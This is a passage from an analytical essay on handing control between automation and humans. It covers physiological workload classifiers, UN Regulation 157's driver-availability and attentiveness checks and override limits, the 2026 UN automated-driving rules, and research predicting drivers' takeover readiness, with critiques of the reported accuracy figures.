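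In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007), Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force studied operators who supervised simulated drones and evaluated possible targets. Sensors recorded each operator's brain activity, eye movements and heartbeats during an easy and a hard version of the task. An artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns by adjusting many numerical weights, learned to distinguish that operator's readings in the two versions. The operators then did the task again and got more time to evaluate the targets whenever the network classified their workload as high. The study also included random aiding.

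This aiding improved performance by about 50%, according to *The Effects of Day-to-Day Variability of Physiological Data* (Christensen, Estepp and colleagues, 2013), which Wilson and Russell co-wrote. The improvement was significantly greater than with aiding at random times. It was also greater when Wilson and Russell set the hard level separately for each operator than when they used a group average, which suggests that the same amount of work overloads some people and not others.

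This is better evidence for physiological triggers than anything in the Honeywell experiments, but software that gave extra time whenever the task was hard might have done just as well without any sensors. The network learned to recognise the hard version of the task, and the simulator already had a record of which version it was running. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* calls triggers such as task difficulty, the weather and time spent on the task *covariate* metrics, meaning that they don't depend on the operator. Physiology is most likely to be worth measuring where the machine cannot detect how hard the work is, or where people differ greatly in how well they cope.

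### Why the classifiers drift

A classifier fitted to one person on one day may work poorly for someone else, or for the same person later. Christensen and colleagues tested this with eight people who did part of the NASA task battery on five days spread over a month. Their classifiers used 193 measures of brain activity, eye movements, blinking and heartbeats to distinguish easy from hard periods, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers were about 99% accurate when the training and test data came from the same days. The best accuracy on a new day was 83%, from a neural network trained on the other four days.

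The participants had practised thoroughly and performed about equally well on all five days, so learning probably doesn't explain the drop. For some people, a measure that was higher during hard work on the first day was lower during hard work on the second. A classifier that has learned the first day's pattern will label hard work on the second day as easy, and more data from the first day won't correct the error.

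The 99% also makes the drop look bigger than it is. The researchers cut the recordings into 40-second windows that overlapped by 35 seconds, then assigned them at random to training or testing, so many test windows were nearly copies of training windows. When they separated the data by time, most of the loss appeared within hours, and a two-week gap was no worse than a one-day gap. Klosterman, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *Day-to-day variability in hybrid, passive brain-computer interfaces*, add that complex thinking makes the signals shift more than simple reactions do.

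Christensen and colleagues found that recalibrating the classifier with two and a half minutes each of easy and hard work from the new day improved its accuracy for the session that followed, but the benefit had faded by the next test day. They argue that 83% accuracy would already be useful for detecting overload in dangerous work. But if an operator is overloaded only 5% of the time, about four out of five alarms will be false, assuming the classifier is equally accurate in both states. That many false alarms may be acceptable for an aid that does no harm when it isn't needed.

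Differences between people are harder to fix with a few minutes of data. In *The Brain Is Faster than the Hand in Split-Second Intentions*, researchers trained a decoder on one person's brain signals during simulated flight to detect responses to sudden disturbances of the aircraft. When they applied it to six other people, it detected 78% of these responses in one person and 17% in another.

The equipment has improved a great deal since Honeywell's backpack. D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight*, recorded six experienced US Army helicopter pilots with a wireless EEG headset and a chest-strap heart monitor. Over about 100 simulated flights, NASA's engagement index rose and fell at similar points for all the pilots, rising, for instance, when they flew low along a river valley, but its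 absolute level differed a lot from pilot to pilot. When the same pilot repeated a flight, agreement between the index readings averaged 0.59 in one scenario and 0.69 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pilots also rated their own workload every 30 seconds by pressing one of five buttons, and these ratings were more repeatable, at 0.74 to 0.85. The buttons are therefore a cheap alternative to the headset, although repeatable ratings can still be wrong.

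Some newer work aims to measure something closer to readiness. *A Neuroadaptive Cognitive Deployment Framework for Human–System Integration* (Cripe, 2026) proposes an index of how readily a person's brain can engage with a task, for use in systems that simplify the work when overload is likely. In 243 people, a version of the index based only on resting EEG explained about 4% of the variation in a test of mental efficiency. A correlation that weak may interest researchers studying groups, but it is far too weak for deciding what one person can handle. Cripe has not yet tested the real-time version.

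### Who should decide

The Honeywell and Air Force systems were both adaptive, meaning the machine decided when to help. The main argument for this is that overloaded people have trouble noticing that they need help and asking for it. In the extreme case, they can't ask at all. Dorneich and colleagues cite an aircraft system that pulls up automatically when a crash is so close that the pilot must be incapacitated or not paying attention. Teo (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system*, describes a milder system in which a robot takes on small tasks unasked, such as messaging for help, when its operator's workload threatens performance, and returns full control when the workload eases.

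Supporters of adaptable automation reply that the person usually knows more about the situation than the sensors can detect. A racing heart may mean that a soldier is overwhelmed, or that he is frightened but coping well. The person also has to notice and understand help that arrives unannounced, which adds work at a bad moment. And busy people don't always want less control, as Sinaiko saw when men overrode a computer more often under heavy loads.

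Experiments have not settled whether the machine or the person should choose the level of automation. Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in performance, but their participants rated the workload as lower when the machine decided. Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, also found that choosing the level added to people's workload, but the people who chose were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions. Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012), in *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress*, found no clear difference in performance among 36 people running a simulated process plant. In their experiment, though, automation triggered by the person's performance produced more workload, fatigue and anxiety, while people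 who controlled the automation themselves managed the plant more actively.

The machines in the two 2012 experiments did not use brain signals, so the results are only indirect evidence about the Scheduler. But noticing changes and staying active are probably worth some extra effort for someone whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Letting the machine decide makes the most sense in emergencies, when there is no time to ask the person. It makes the least sense during long periods of supervision, when the person can press a button and benefits from having to think about it.

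*Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) cites an experiment in which triggers based on heart rate moved tasks between person and machine more often than triggers based on performance did, while the benefits varied by task. Vogl, who works at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, argues that detecting a change in someone's state justifies intervening only if the designer has evidence that the change predicts a specific problem and that the proposed action would make that problem less likely. He warns that a system which keeps updating a person's baseline may gradually come to treat exhaustion as normal. And when the sensors fail to produce a usable estimate, the system should not treat that as a sign that the person is fine.

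In Vogl's hypothetical example, a pilot is flying an approach by hand when her gaze narrows, her radio replies slow down and the aircraft starts to drift off course. The system cannot distinguish fatigue from overload or effort, so it predicts only that she is likely to stray too far from the approach path in the next 30 seconds, and it postpones a routine reminder until that period is over. It leaves the flight controls and every critical alert alone, because a prediction of trouble does not show that the machine would fly better than she would. Vogl accepts that these extra checks aren't worth their complexity if they don't lead to better decisions than a simpler system makes.

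## The UN rule that makes a car check its driver before handing over

The Honeywell and Air Force systems were experiments, but the law requires a readiness check in some cars. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches without the driver's input. Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve models for sale. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the amended text that took effect in January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. The road must have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and be closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

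While the system is on, it has to handle every situation, including its own failures. The driver must stay ready to take over in case the car reaches its motorway exit, meets bad weather or develops a fault. National traffic law, not the regulation, determines what the driver may do in the meantime.

### One handback, second by second

The system will switch on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car judges the driver available to take over. The road, the weather and the equipment must also be suitable. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car normally issues a *transition demand*, a signal for the driver to resume driving. Unbuckling the belt or leaving the seat for more than a second triggers one.

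Availability is harder to detect than a fastened belt. The car must have found at least two separate signs of it within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, eye closure, conscious movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver operates. Manufacturers choose the signs and must justify them with evidence. At this stage the car is checking whether the driver is present and awake, as the copilots of flight 447 were. A driver absorbed in a film blinks and shifts in the seat, and would probably pass.

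Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the car has registered both signs, and the manufacturer has used every second the rule allows before the demand. If the car keeps its speed and then stops as early as it may, the handback goes like this:

| Seconds since the last signs | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Judges the driver unavailable and gives a warning | 1.1 km |
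| 45 | Issues a transition demand | 1.6 km |
| 49 | Escalates the demand | 1.8 km |
| 55 | Starts to stop by itself | 2.0 km |
| 64 | Comes to a standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | 2.1 km |

The transition demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and includes a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Entertainment on the car's own screens must stop at once, though a video on the driver's phone will keep playing. Within four seconds, the demand must become more urgent and add a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.

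The car may judge the driver unavailable at any time, so a camera that detects closed eyes could save most of the first 30 seconds. After the transition demand, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it starts to stop, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure. The regulation sets no maximum for this wait.

When the car judges its driver unavailable, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits for an answer. A driver who was awake all along can respond, and if nobody does, the car has better grounds for stopping. The same sequence begins if the car can monitor fewer than two signs that the driver is available, perhaps because sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. This fits Vogl's advice that a system should not treat a missing estimate as evidence that the person is fine. However, a driver whose eyes the camera reads badly may get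 many needless interruptions.

When the end of the automated stretch is known in advance, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second wait and another 160 while braking, so the demand has to come at least 520 metres ahead.

Unexpected events leave less time. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. If a lorry's load falls into the road at that range, a driver who needs ten seconds to take over will be too late. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself, as Bainbridge recommended for trouble that develops within seconds.

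If the driver still hasn't responded, the car carries out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops in the least risky place it can reach. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, while simpler systems may stop in their own lane. After the stop, the automation switches off and the car stays put until the driver moves it. The driver cannot use the automation again until they restart the engine.

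This manoeuvre limits the harm of withholding control from a ready driver (*W* in the formula for the simplest gate). But *W* is not close to zero, because other vehicles can hit a car stopped in a motorway lane and injure the people inside.

### Getting the wheel back

A driver who notices the transition demand will probably take hold of the steering wheel. Under paragraph 6.2.5.2(b), this ends the automation only "provided the system confirms the driver is attentive". The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, they are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or their head movements are mainly directed towards driving. Manufacturers may use other criteria if they can show these are equally safe.

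This check is a gate, and it prevents a half-awake driver from turning off a working system by resting a hand on the wheel. But the driver has several ways around it:

| What the driver does during a transition demand | Effect |
|---|---|
| Grips the wheel and is judged attentive | Automation ends |
| Grips the wheel and is not judged attentive | Automation continues |
| Holds the wheel and steers hard enough | Automation ends |
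| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the car is braking | Automation ends |
| Holds the wheel and overrides the car's speed with the accelerator | Automation ends |
| Brakes without holding the wheel | The driver controls the braking, but the automation stays on |
| Uses the off switch while in control of the steering | Automation ends |

Under paragraph 6.2.5.1, a driver can end the automation by steering, braking or accelerating. The driver's attentiveness can affect how hard they have to steer, but it plays no part when they use the brake or accelerator. Paragraph 6.2.5.2 leaves the off switch out of its list of the "only" ways to end the automation during a demand, but paragraph 5.4.4.1 treats using the switch as a proper response. Paragraph 5.4.4.1 is surely the more sensible guide, since pressing an off switch is the clearest request a driver can make.

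An attentive driver whom the camera misjudges should still be able to take control by steering more firmly, braking or pressing the switch. Because a false refusal is so easy to override, it makes sense for the car to be strict about a hand that merely touches the wheel.

The arrangement is weak because force is a poor sign of readiness. Someone who wakes in a panic and wrenches the wheel may get control sooner than someone who grips it calmly while the camera fails to detect their eyes. The copilot of flight 447 moved his stick almost to its limits within seconds of taking over, so he would have passed a test based on force alone.

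### Whether the driver can always override

The introduction to Regulation 157 states that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". *Override* here means only an input to a control that takes priority over the automation while it is still on, so a driver can override the car's braking without ending the automation. Even so, the numbered paragraphs set conditions on overriding that the introduction does not mention.

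A driver can override the car by steering, but only above a "reasonable threshold" of force and duration, which is meant to prevent accidental overrides such as a knee bumping the wheel. Paragraph 6.3.1 requires this threshold to depend partly on the criteria used to judge attentiveness. Presumably an inattentive driver has to steer harder or for longer, but the paragraph gives no figures and no upper limit. Manufacturers must justify their thresholds to the technical service, the body that tests the vehicle for approval.

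The details could matter a great deal. Suppose a manufacturer requires half a second of steering from an attentive driver and two seconds from an inattentive one. At 130 km/h, the car would travel another 54 metres before handing over to the driver it judged inattentive. That driver may in fact be watching the traffic. Someone who has turned to look at a motorcycle beside the car is looking neither at the road ahead nor at a mirror, so the car would have to interpret the head movement correctly to recognise that they are attentive.

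Paragraph 6.3.6 allows a more serious restriction. If the car detects that the driver's input is creating an imminent risk of collision, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. The risk is imminent if the car could not avoid the collision without braking at 5 m/s² or more. This rule applies whatever the driver's state, so even an alert driver's steering may have less effect than usual.

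In many such cases the car will be right, for instance when a driver starts to swerve into a vehicle in a blind spot. But drivers also swerve because they have seen something the car has missed. Suppose the car fails to detect a mattress on the road and wrongly detects a vehicle in the next lane. When the driver tries to steer around the mattress, the car resists to avoid the nonexistent vehicle. A better estimate of the driver's attention would not help, because the error is in what the car detects on the road.

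During an emergency manoeuvre, paragraph 6.2.5.3 also allows but does not require the car to delay ending the automation until the risk of an imminent collision has passed. Such a manoeuvre involves braking harder than 5 m/s², a sudden swerve, or both. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about seven seconds, so the delay will usually be short, but a driver's objection would matter most during that time. Another paragraph lists the driver deactivating the system as one way an emergency manoeuvre can end.

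The exception for severe failures of the car or its automation is the hardest to assess. In these cases, paragraphs 6.2.5.4 and 6.3.7 let the manufacturer use "different strategies" for deactivation and override. The manufacturer must declare them, and the technical service must check that they lead to a safe transfer of control to the driver. The calculation for the simplest gate suggests that a failing machine should hand over more readily, which these paragraphs allow but do not require.

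The promise in the introduction is roughly true for an attentive driver in ordinary traffic, and even an inattentive driver can usually take control by holding the wheel and braking. But it is overstated for the moments before a likely collision and for severe failures. Some of these exceptions have good reasons, because a startled person can turn a near miss into a crash. It would still be more accurate to tell drivers that the car may sometimes resist them.

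### What the car must record

Each car must carry a recorder that logs interactions between the driver and the automation. The recorder must be working before the automation can switch on. For each event, it stores the date, the time to within a second, and the cause if the regulation lists one.

The required events include every transition demand, with separate codes for an unavailable driver and for a driver who has left the seat or unbuckled. The recorder must also log the start of each minimum risk manoeuvre, the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, and any reduction or suppression of the driver's input. This last record should let investigators find out whether a car resisted the driver's attempt to swerve before a collision.

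The rule's list of events to record has no entry for a driver who grips the wheel but isn't given control because the car judges them inattentive. The listed causes of deactivation include the off switch, steering, braking and accelerating, but not an attentive driver gripping the wheel. A delay in ending the automation during an emergency has no separate entry either. Manufacturers may record more than the rule requires, but the required data isn't enough to work out how often the check denies drivers control or how often it is wrong.

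This is a strange gap, because a regulator would most want to know the gate's error rate on real roads. A test with cooperative drivers in good light may be a poor guide to how often the gate misjudges people with drooping eyelids or thick glasses. If the recorder logged each refused grip and what the driver did over the next few seconds, manufacturers could at least look for drivers whom the car repeatedly refuses, though the log would not prove that those drivers were ready.

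### Cars whose drivers must keep watching

Few people have driven a car that allows them to look away from the road. Honda leased out 100 such cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with a system for the 7 Series in 2024. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class it presented in January 2026, so European buyers had very little choice at the start of that year.

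Far more cars have systems that steer and control the speed but need the driver to watch the road throughout. UN Regulation 171 covers these driver control assistance systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist the driver but don't replace them, and only a more automated system may let the driver disengage from driving. The car checks the driver's attention to keep them supervising for the whole journey.

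The rules for assisted driving check where people look much more strictly than those for automated lane keeping. Under the original version of Regulation 171, which covers assisted driving, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and an alarm sounded if they looked away for five seconds, according to ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology. Someone using automated lane keeping might look away for half an hour and still count as available. The rules differ because of what each car can do alone. If an assisted car misses a hazard, only the driver can deal with it, and the car may not issue a transition demand because it hasn't detected a problem.

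The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, welcomed part of this approach. Its *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* calls the checks a significant improvement on the older rule, which only required a car to detect whether the driver was holding the wheel. A hand on the wheel is even weaker evidence of attention than gaze, since a person can hold the wheel while reading.

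ETSC strongly opposed a later expansion of Regulation 171 that allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, which ETSC published in January 2026, its automation specialist Frank Mütze points out that the human remains "100% legally responsible" for what the car does. He calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have someone monitor a complex machine for long periods and then step in within a split second.

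Mackworth's vigilance experiments support the objection, and as the assistance improves, drivers will have less to keep them alert. The expanded rules' main safeguard requires drivers to remain "visually engaged", but people can look without noticing, as Bainbridge's log-keepers did. The safeguard therefore depends on whether a driver's gaze predicts how well they will respond, and the evidence on that comes mostly from driving experiments.

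Two arguments for hands-free driving support using a camera more than they support letting go of the wheel. Merat and colleagues stressed that taking one's hands off the wheel is different from ceasing to pay attention, and a camera that catches a driver looking at a phone may prevent crashes that a wheel sensor would not. A manufacturer could use the camera and still require drivers to hold the wheel.

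ETSC's point about responsibility is harder to answer. With automated lane keeping, if a driver fails the availability check, the car warns them, issues a transition demand and, if necessary, stops. An assisted car may give no warning to a driver whose mind has wandered while their eyes stay on the road, and the driver is still responsible if the car then makes a mistake, even though the check missed the lapse.

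### The broader rules of 2026

In June 2026, UN members adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving in general, including cars that need no driver on call. UN News (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted one of them, a global technical regulation, on 24 June, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Countries have to bring this regulation into their own law before it affects any car, as the US road safety agency, NHTSA, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

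The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in late 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) said the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries objected within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. The standard is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the global regulation does not prescribe a single "bright-line performance metric".

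This flexibility could improve handbacks, because a manufacturer could argue for different times depending on the driver's state. Ten seconds may be plenty for a driver who was looking out of the window but too few for one who was asleep. The drawback is that a safety case is harder to check than a fixed ten seconds, which anyone can time. Reviewing the safety case takes an expert, and a generous assumption about drivers could go unnoticed.

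The new rules call the person on standby a *fallback user*. According to AUTOCRYPT's summary, the system must verify that this person is ready before transferring control, and if no one is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. Cars designed to work without a fallback user don't need anyone on standby.

Before a handback is complete, the person must be "suitably engaged". Proposed amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, indicate that the adopted test checks for contact with the steering wheel as well as gaze. This looks stricter than Regulation 157. Under that rule, a driver who grips the wheel needs to show only one sign of attentiveness, which can be a head movement, and braking can bypass the gaze check.

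The gaze part of the test is broader, though, and requires the person to look at "the driving task relevant area". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the zones that a proposed explanation would include: the windscreen, three mirrors, the left and right windows, and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the traffic, the person might have to glance at only one zone or look at several. The driver watching a motorcycle through the side window would be more likely to pass than under Regulation 157, but a driver staring at the speedometer might pass too. The accompanying guidance document is not due for a vote until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

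### Proposals to refuse or take back control

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed changes to the new rules that would make the check on the driver more explicit. If the person were not suitably engaged when the time for a handback ran out, the car would have to cancel the handback and bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. If the person had asked for control, the car could resume automated driving instead. In either case, it would have to tell the person promptly that it had cancelled the handback, and why.

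The explanation would be valuable because a driver who learns that the car could not see their eyes can take off their sunglasses, whereas one who gets no explanation may pull harder on the wheel or give up. Untrained students in Prinzel, Pope and Freeman's experiment similarly did not know why the computer kept changing their task.

Another proposal concerns cars that work without a fallback user. If someone in such a car asked to drive, the car would begin the transfer only if it could assess that person as available. The five sponsors worried that manufacturers might read the existing text as requiring the car to start a transfer whenever a user asked.

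This would block a person from taking over if they weren't ready to drive. The case for it is fairly strong when the car can drive the whole route itself, because the person may be drunk or may have just woken up, and a working car can keep driving. The case is much weaker if they want to take over because the car is driving badly.

A separate right to make the car stop would resolve much of this conflict. A drunk passenger who notices the car heading the wrong way down a road should not get the steering wheel, but has good reason to want the car to stop. Stopping usually takes less skill than driving, so a rule could require less readiness for it. However, a careless request to stop on a busy motorway could also cause a crash.

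The same group wants to change the handover so that the automated system keeps the vehicle safe until the handover is complete, gradually reducing its control as the driver takes over. If the vehicle started to respond unsafely, the system could take back some or all of the control. The group also wants the definition of "suitably engaged" to require that the person respond appropriately to the transition and be physically positioned to operate the controls, instead of requiring contact with the wheel.

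These changes would let the car judge some of a person's driving as well as where they are looking. A gradual transfer might suit a driver whose first movements are far too large. But the car would have to distinguish clumsy steering from a sharp turn made for good reason. If it got that wrong, the driver could lose control of the car while avoiding a hazard.

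## Predicting how well a driver will take over

A driver can pass the attentiveness check in Regulation 157 by looking at the road, but this is weak evidence that they will steer well a moment later. Researchers have therefore tried to predict how well drivers will take over. They put people in driving simulators, record their physiological signals and behaviour, hand them control, and train a program to find the patterns that come before good and bad takeovers.

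### The Michigan experiment

Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023). In their experiment, 32 people with an average age of 26 sat in front of three screens showing a road. The simulated car handled steering, speed and navigation while they played Tetris, which kept their eyes off the road and their hands off the wheel. Several times, the automation reached its limits and they had to take over.

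The researchers recorded where people looked, their pupil size, their heart rate and their galvanic skin response (how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating). They then tried several kinds of model on the readings from just before each takeover. The best was a *random forest*, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. Readings from the last 9 to 14 seconds gave the best predictions, with a peak at 11. The skin measures contributed most, followed by heart rate. The researchers saw great potential in models that adapt to one driver, which fits the trouble Christensen and colleagues had with classifiers that drift from person to person and day to day.

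The foundation's summary ranks the models without giving their accuracy or defining a successful takeover. A similar study, *Predicting takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, gives some idea of how accurate a random forest can be with such data. Its best model was right 70.2% of the time. But the model was predicting how drivers rated their own takeovers, and people can misjudge their own behaviour, as the pilots in the engine study did.

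It is also unclear what a skin sensor adds to a readiness check. Skin conductance rises with arousal, whatever the cause, so it may rise equally in a driver who has just lost a game of Tetris and in one who has just noticed brake lights ahead, even though only the second driver is aware of what is happening on the road.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Researchers build models to predict several different measures of a takeover. The simplest is takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

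Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the studies in one earlier analysis, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers testing real cars gave averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, so simulator results may not apply on the road. The distributions also have a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning designed around the average will be too short for many of the people who most need it.

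A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to respond when they had five seconds before the hazard, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. People given more time generally respond more slowly but act better afterward. A model trained only to predict takeover time would have rated the copilot of flight 447 highly, because he took the controls almost at once.

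| Target | Typical measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Seconds until the driver steers or brakes deliberately | Whether the action was the right one |
| Takeover quality | Hardest braking, sharpest steering, shortest time to a collision | A hazard the driver never noticed but happened not to hit |
| Understanding of the scene | Patterns of gaze, or questions about the traffic | Whether the driver can carry out the manoeuvre |

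Takeover quality has no accepted definition either. The review lists 38 indicators that researchers have used. A driver who brakes hard for a stopped lorry scores badly on smoothness but well on distance from the lorry. Two studies that use different indicators can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of driver.

Drivers who are watching the road may still not understand the situation. *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation* (Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which drivers had their eyes on the road, and so would all have passed a gaze check, but still failed to avoid a crash when the automation malfunctioned, apparently because they did not expect it to fail. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports that awareness of the situation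 mainly affected how efficiently drivers responded, while their spare mental capacity had more effect on how well they took over. If so, a car that measures only one of these will miss some of the drivers who are about to take over badly.

### How ready is ready enough

Gonçalves and colleagues work at the University of Leeds and at Seeing Machines, a driver-monitoring company that funded the research. They say researchers have not agreed on how to measure readiness or what threshold a car should use. Nobody can observe readiness directly, so earlier studies relied on drivers' opinions of their own readiness or on experts' opinions based on videos.

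The Leeds group proposes defining the threshold by crashes instead. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle safety, a hazard is highly controllable if an average driver has a more than 99% chance of avoiding harm. In the Leeds model, a driver is ready for a particular situation if they have at least a 99% chance of responding in time.

To calculate that chance, the model treats the driver as someone gathering evidence. The evidence builds up unevenly, and the driver acts when the total reaches 1. Readiness is the amount the driver already has when the request comes, which works as a head start. The threshold is then

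minimum readiness = 1 − *A*

where *A* is the amount of evidence that a driver has a 99% chance of gathering before time runs out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers in a certain situation gather an average of 0.4 units of evidence per second, with a variance of 0.01 per second. After three seconds the average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so 99% of drivers will have gathered at least 0.80. A driver therefore needs a head start of 0.20 to reach the 1 unit required to respond. Without a head start, about 88% would respond in time. If the warning comes four seconds ahead, 99% of drivers gather at least 1.13 and need no head start, so in this example one more second of warning helps as much as a perfect readiness check.

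The example also shows why a single threshold for all handbacks makes little sense. In a complicated scene, evidence builds up more slowly, so the driver needs a bigger head start. The Leeds model must be refitted for each new situation, and Gonçalves and colleagues propose it as a tool to help designers choose thresholds, not as something a car could run in real time.

### How accuracy hides false releases

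The group tested the model on old recordings of 28 people, each of whom had faced two emergencies in a simulator. The car drove itself for 100 seconds while the person did a memory task. Then the vehicle ahead braked hard, leaving three seconds to avoid a crash. The model estimated readiness from three eye measurements: how unpredictably the gaze moved, how fast the eyelids moved in a blink, and a running score of attention to the road.

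For each drive, the researchers ran many simulations and compared the predicted outcome with what the driver had really done. The model was right about 88% of the time:

| | Driver crashed | Driver avoided the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a crash | 3,721 | 2,093 |
| Model predicted no crash | 4,512 | 45,874 |

The first column shows that the model cleared the driver in 4,512, or 55%, of the 8,233 simulations of drives that ended in a crash. Its score is still high because most drivers didn't crash. A program that always predicted "no crash" would have been right 85% of the time while missing every crash.

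Among the simulations in which the model predicted no crash, the real driver had crashed in 9%, although the model's threshold is supposed to allow only 1%. These results come from the same drives that the researchers used to fit the model, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Gonçalves and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept and attribute the missed crashes partly to the small number of crashes in the data.

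When this model clears a driver, the driver is about 91% likely to avoid a crash. If a false release is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the formula for the simplest gate sets the threshold at 90%, which the model just passes. If a false release is 19 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%, and the car should keep control whatever the model predicts. A crash is surely more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary stop in a safe place, but that may not be true of an unnecessary stop in a motorway lane.

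### Three cameras and two reviewers

Skin and heart sensors are awkward in a family car. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) uses only three cameras, placed in front of the driver, to the side and looking over the shoulder. A neural network combines the raw video with estimates of the driver's head direction, hand position and body posture. It labels the driver "ready" or "not ready" based on the last 1.6 seconds of input. Rezaei and Azarmi envisage that if the driver is not ready, the car would carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre instead of handing back control.

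The researchers filmed 30 drivers in the Leeds simulator and selected 540 moments, each recorded by all three cameras, for a total of 1,620 videos. The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 95.8%, but the detailed results give 95.1% on a set of test videos and 95.4% when the researchers repeatedly split all the videos into different training and test sets.

These figures measure the network's agreement with two experts, who watched the recordings and judged whether the driver was ready about two seconds after a takeover request. They do not measure whether the driver then took over well. If the experts tended to judge drivers ready when they sat upright with both hands on the wheel, the network will have learned to do the same. Both might have judged the drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road to be ready.

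The 95.1% accuracy is less impressive because few of the test videos showed ready drivers. According to the paper's counts, 654 of the 1,620 videos were labelled "ready", and about 613 of those went into training. That leaves about 41 among the 398 test videos, so a program that always answered "not ready" would have scored 90%. The network made about 20 mistakes. If half of them were unready drivers it cleared and half were ready drivers it did not, it cleared 31 drivers correctly and 10 wrongly, so about a quarter of the drivers it cleared were not ready. Rezaei and Azarmi do not publish a table of errors by type, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

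The repeated splits are better evidence, because always answering "not ready" would score only 60% across the whole collection. The network clearly learned something about how the experts judged people, but it is less clear whether it would work on new drivers. There were about 18 moments per driver, and the paper does not report keeping each driver's videos on the same side of a split, so the network may have been tested on people it had trained on. A similar overlap made Christensen and colleagues' workload classifiers look more accurate than they were.

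With head angles alone, the system agreed with the experts only 43% of the time, compared with 69% for hands alone and 71% for body position alone. This matters for rules that rely on where a driver's head is pointing, because someone can face the road with a tablet in their lap and both feet on the seat, and a camera that sees only the face will not capture either. More cameras may solve that problem but cannot correct flaws in the labels.

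### Does it help to time requests by the driver's state?

Even a good predictor might not make handbacks safer. The direct test would time takeover requests by the driver's state for some drivers and at a fixed time for others, then compare how they drove. Such comparisons are very rare, and the work so far does not establish that timing requests by the driver's state reduces collisions. In their review, Liang and colleagues describe research on *adaptive time budgets*, which vary the time between the request and the hazard, as still emerging.

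In an experiment that gave every driver five seconds' warning, tired drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and ran a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. At least some of them would probably have benefited from a longer warning. But that doesn't mean a car can identify tired drivers well enough, or that it should wait to do so before warning them.

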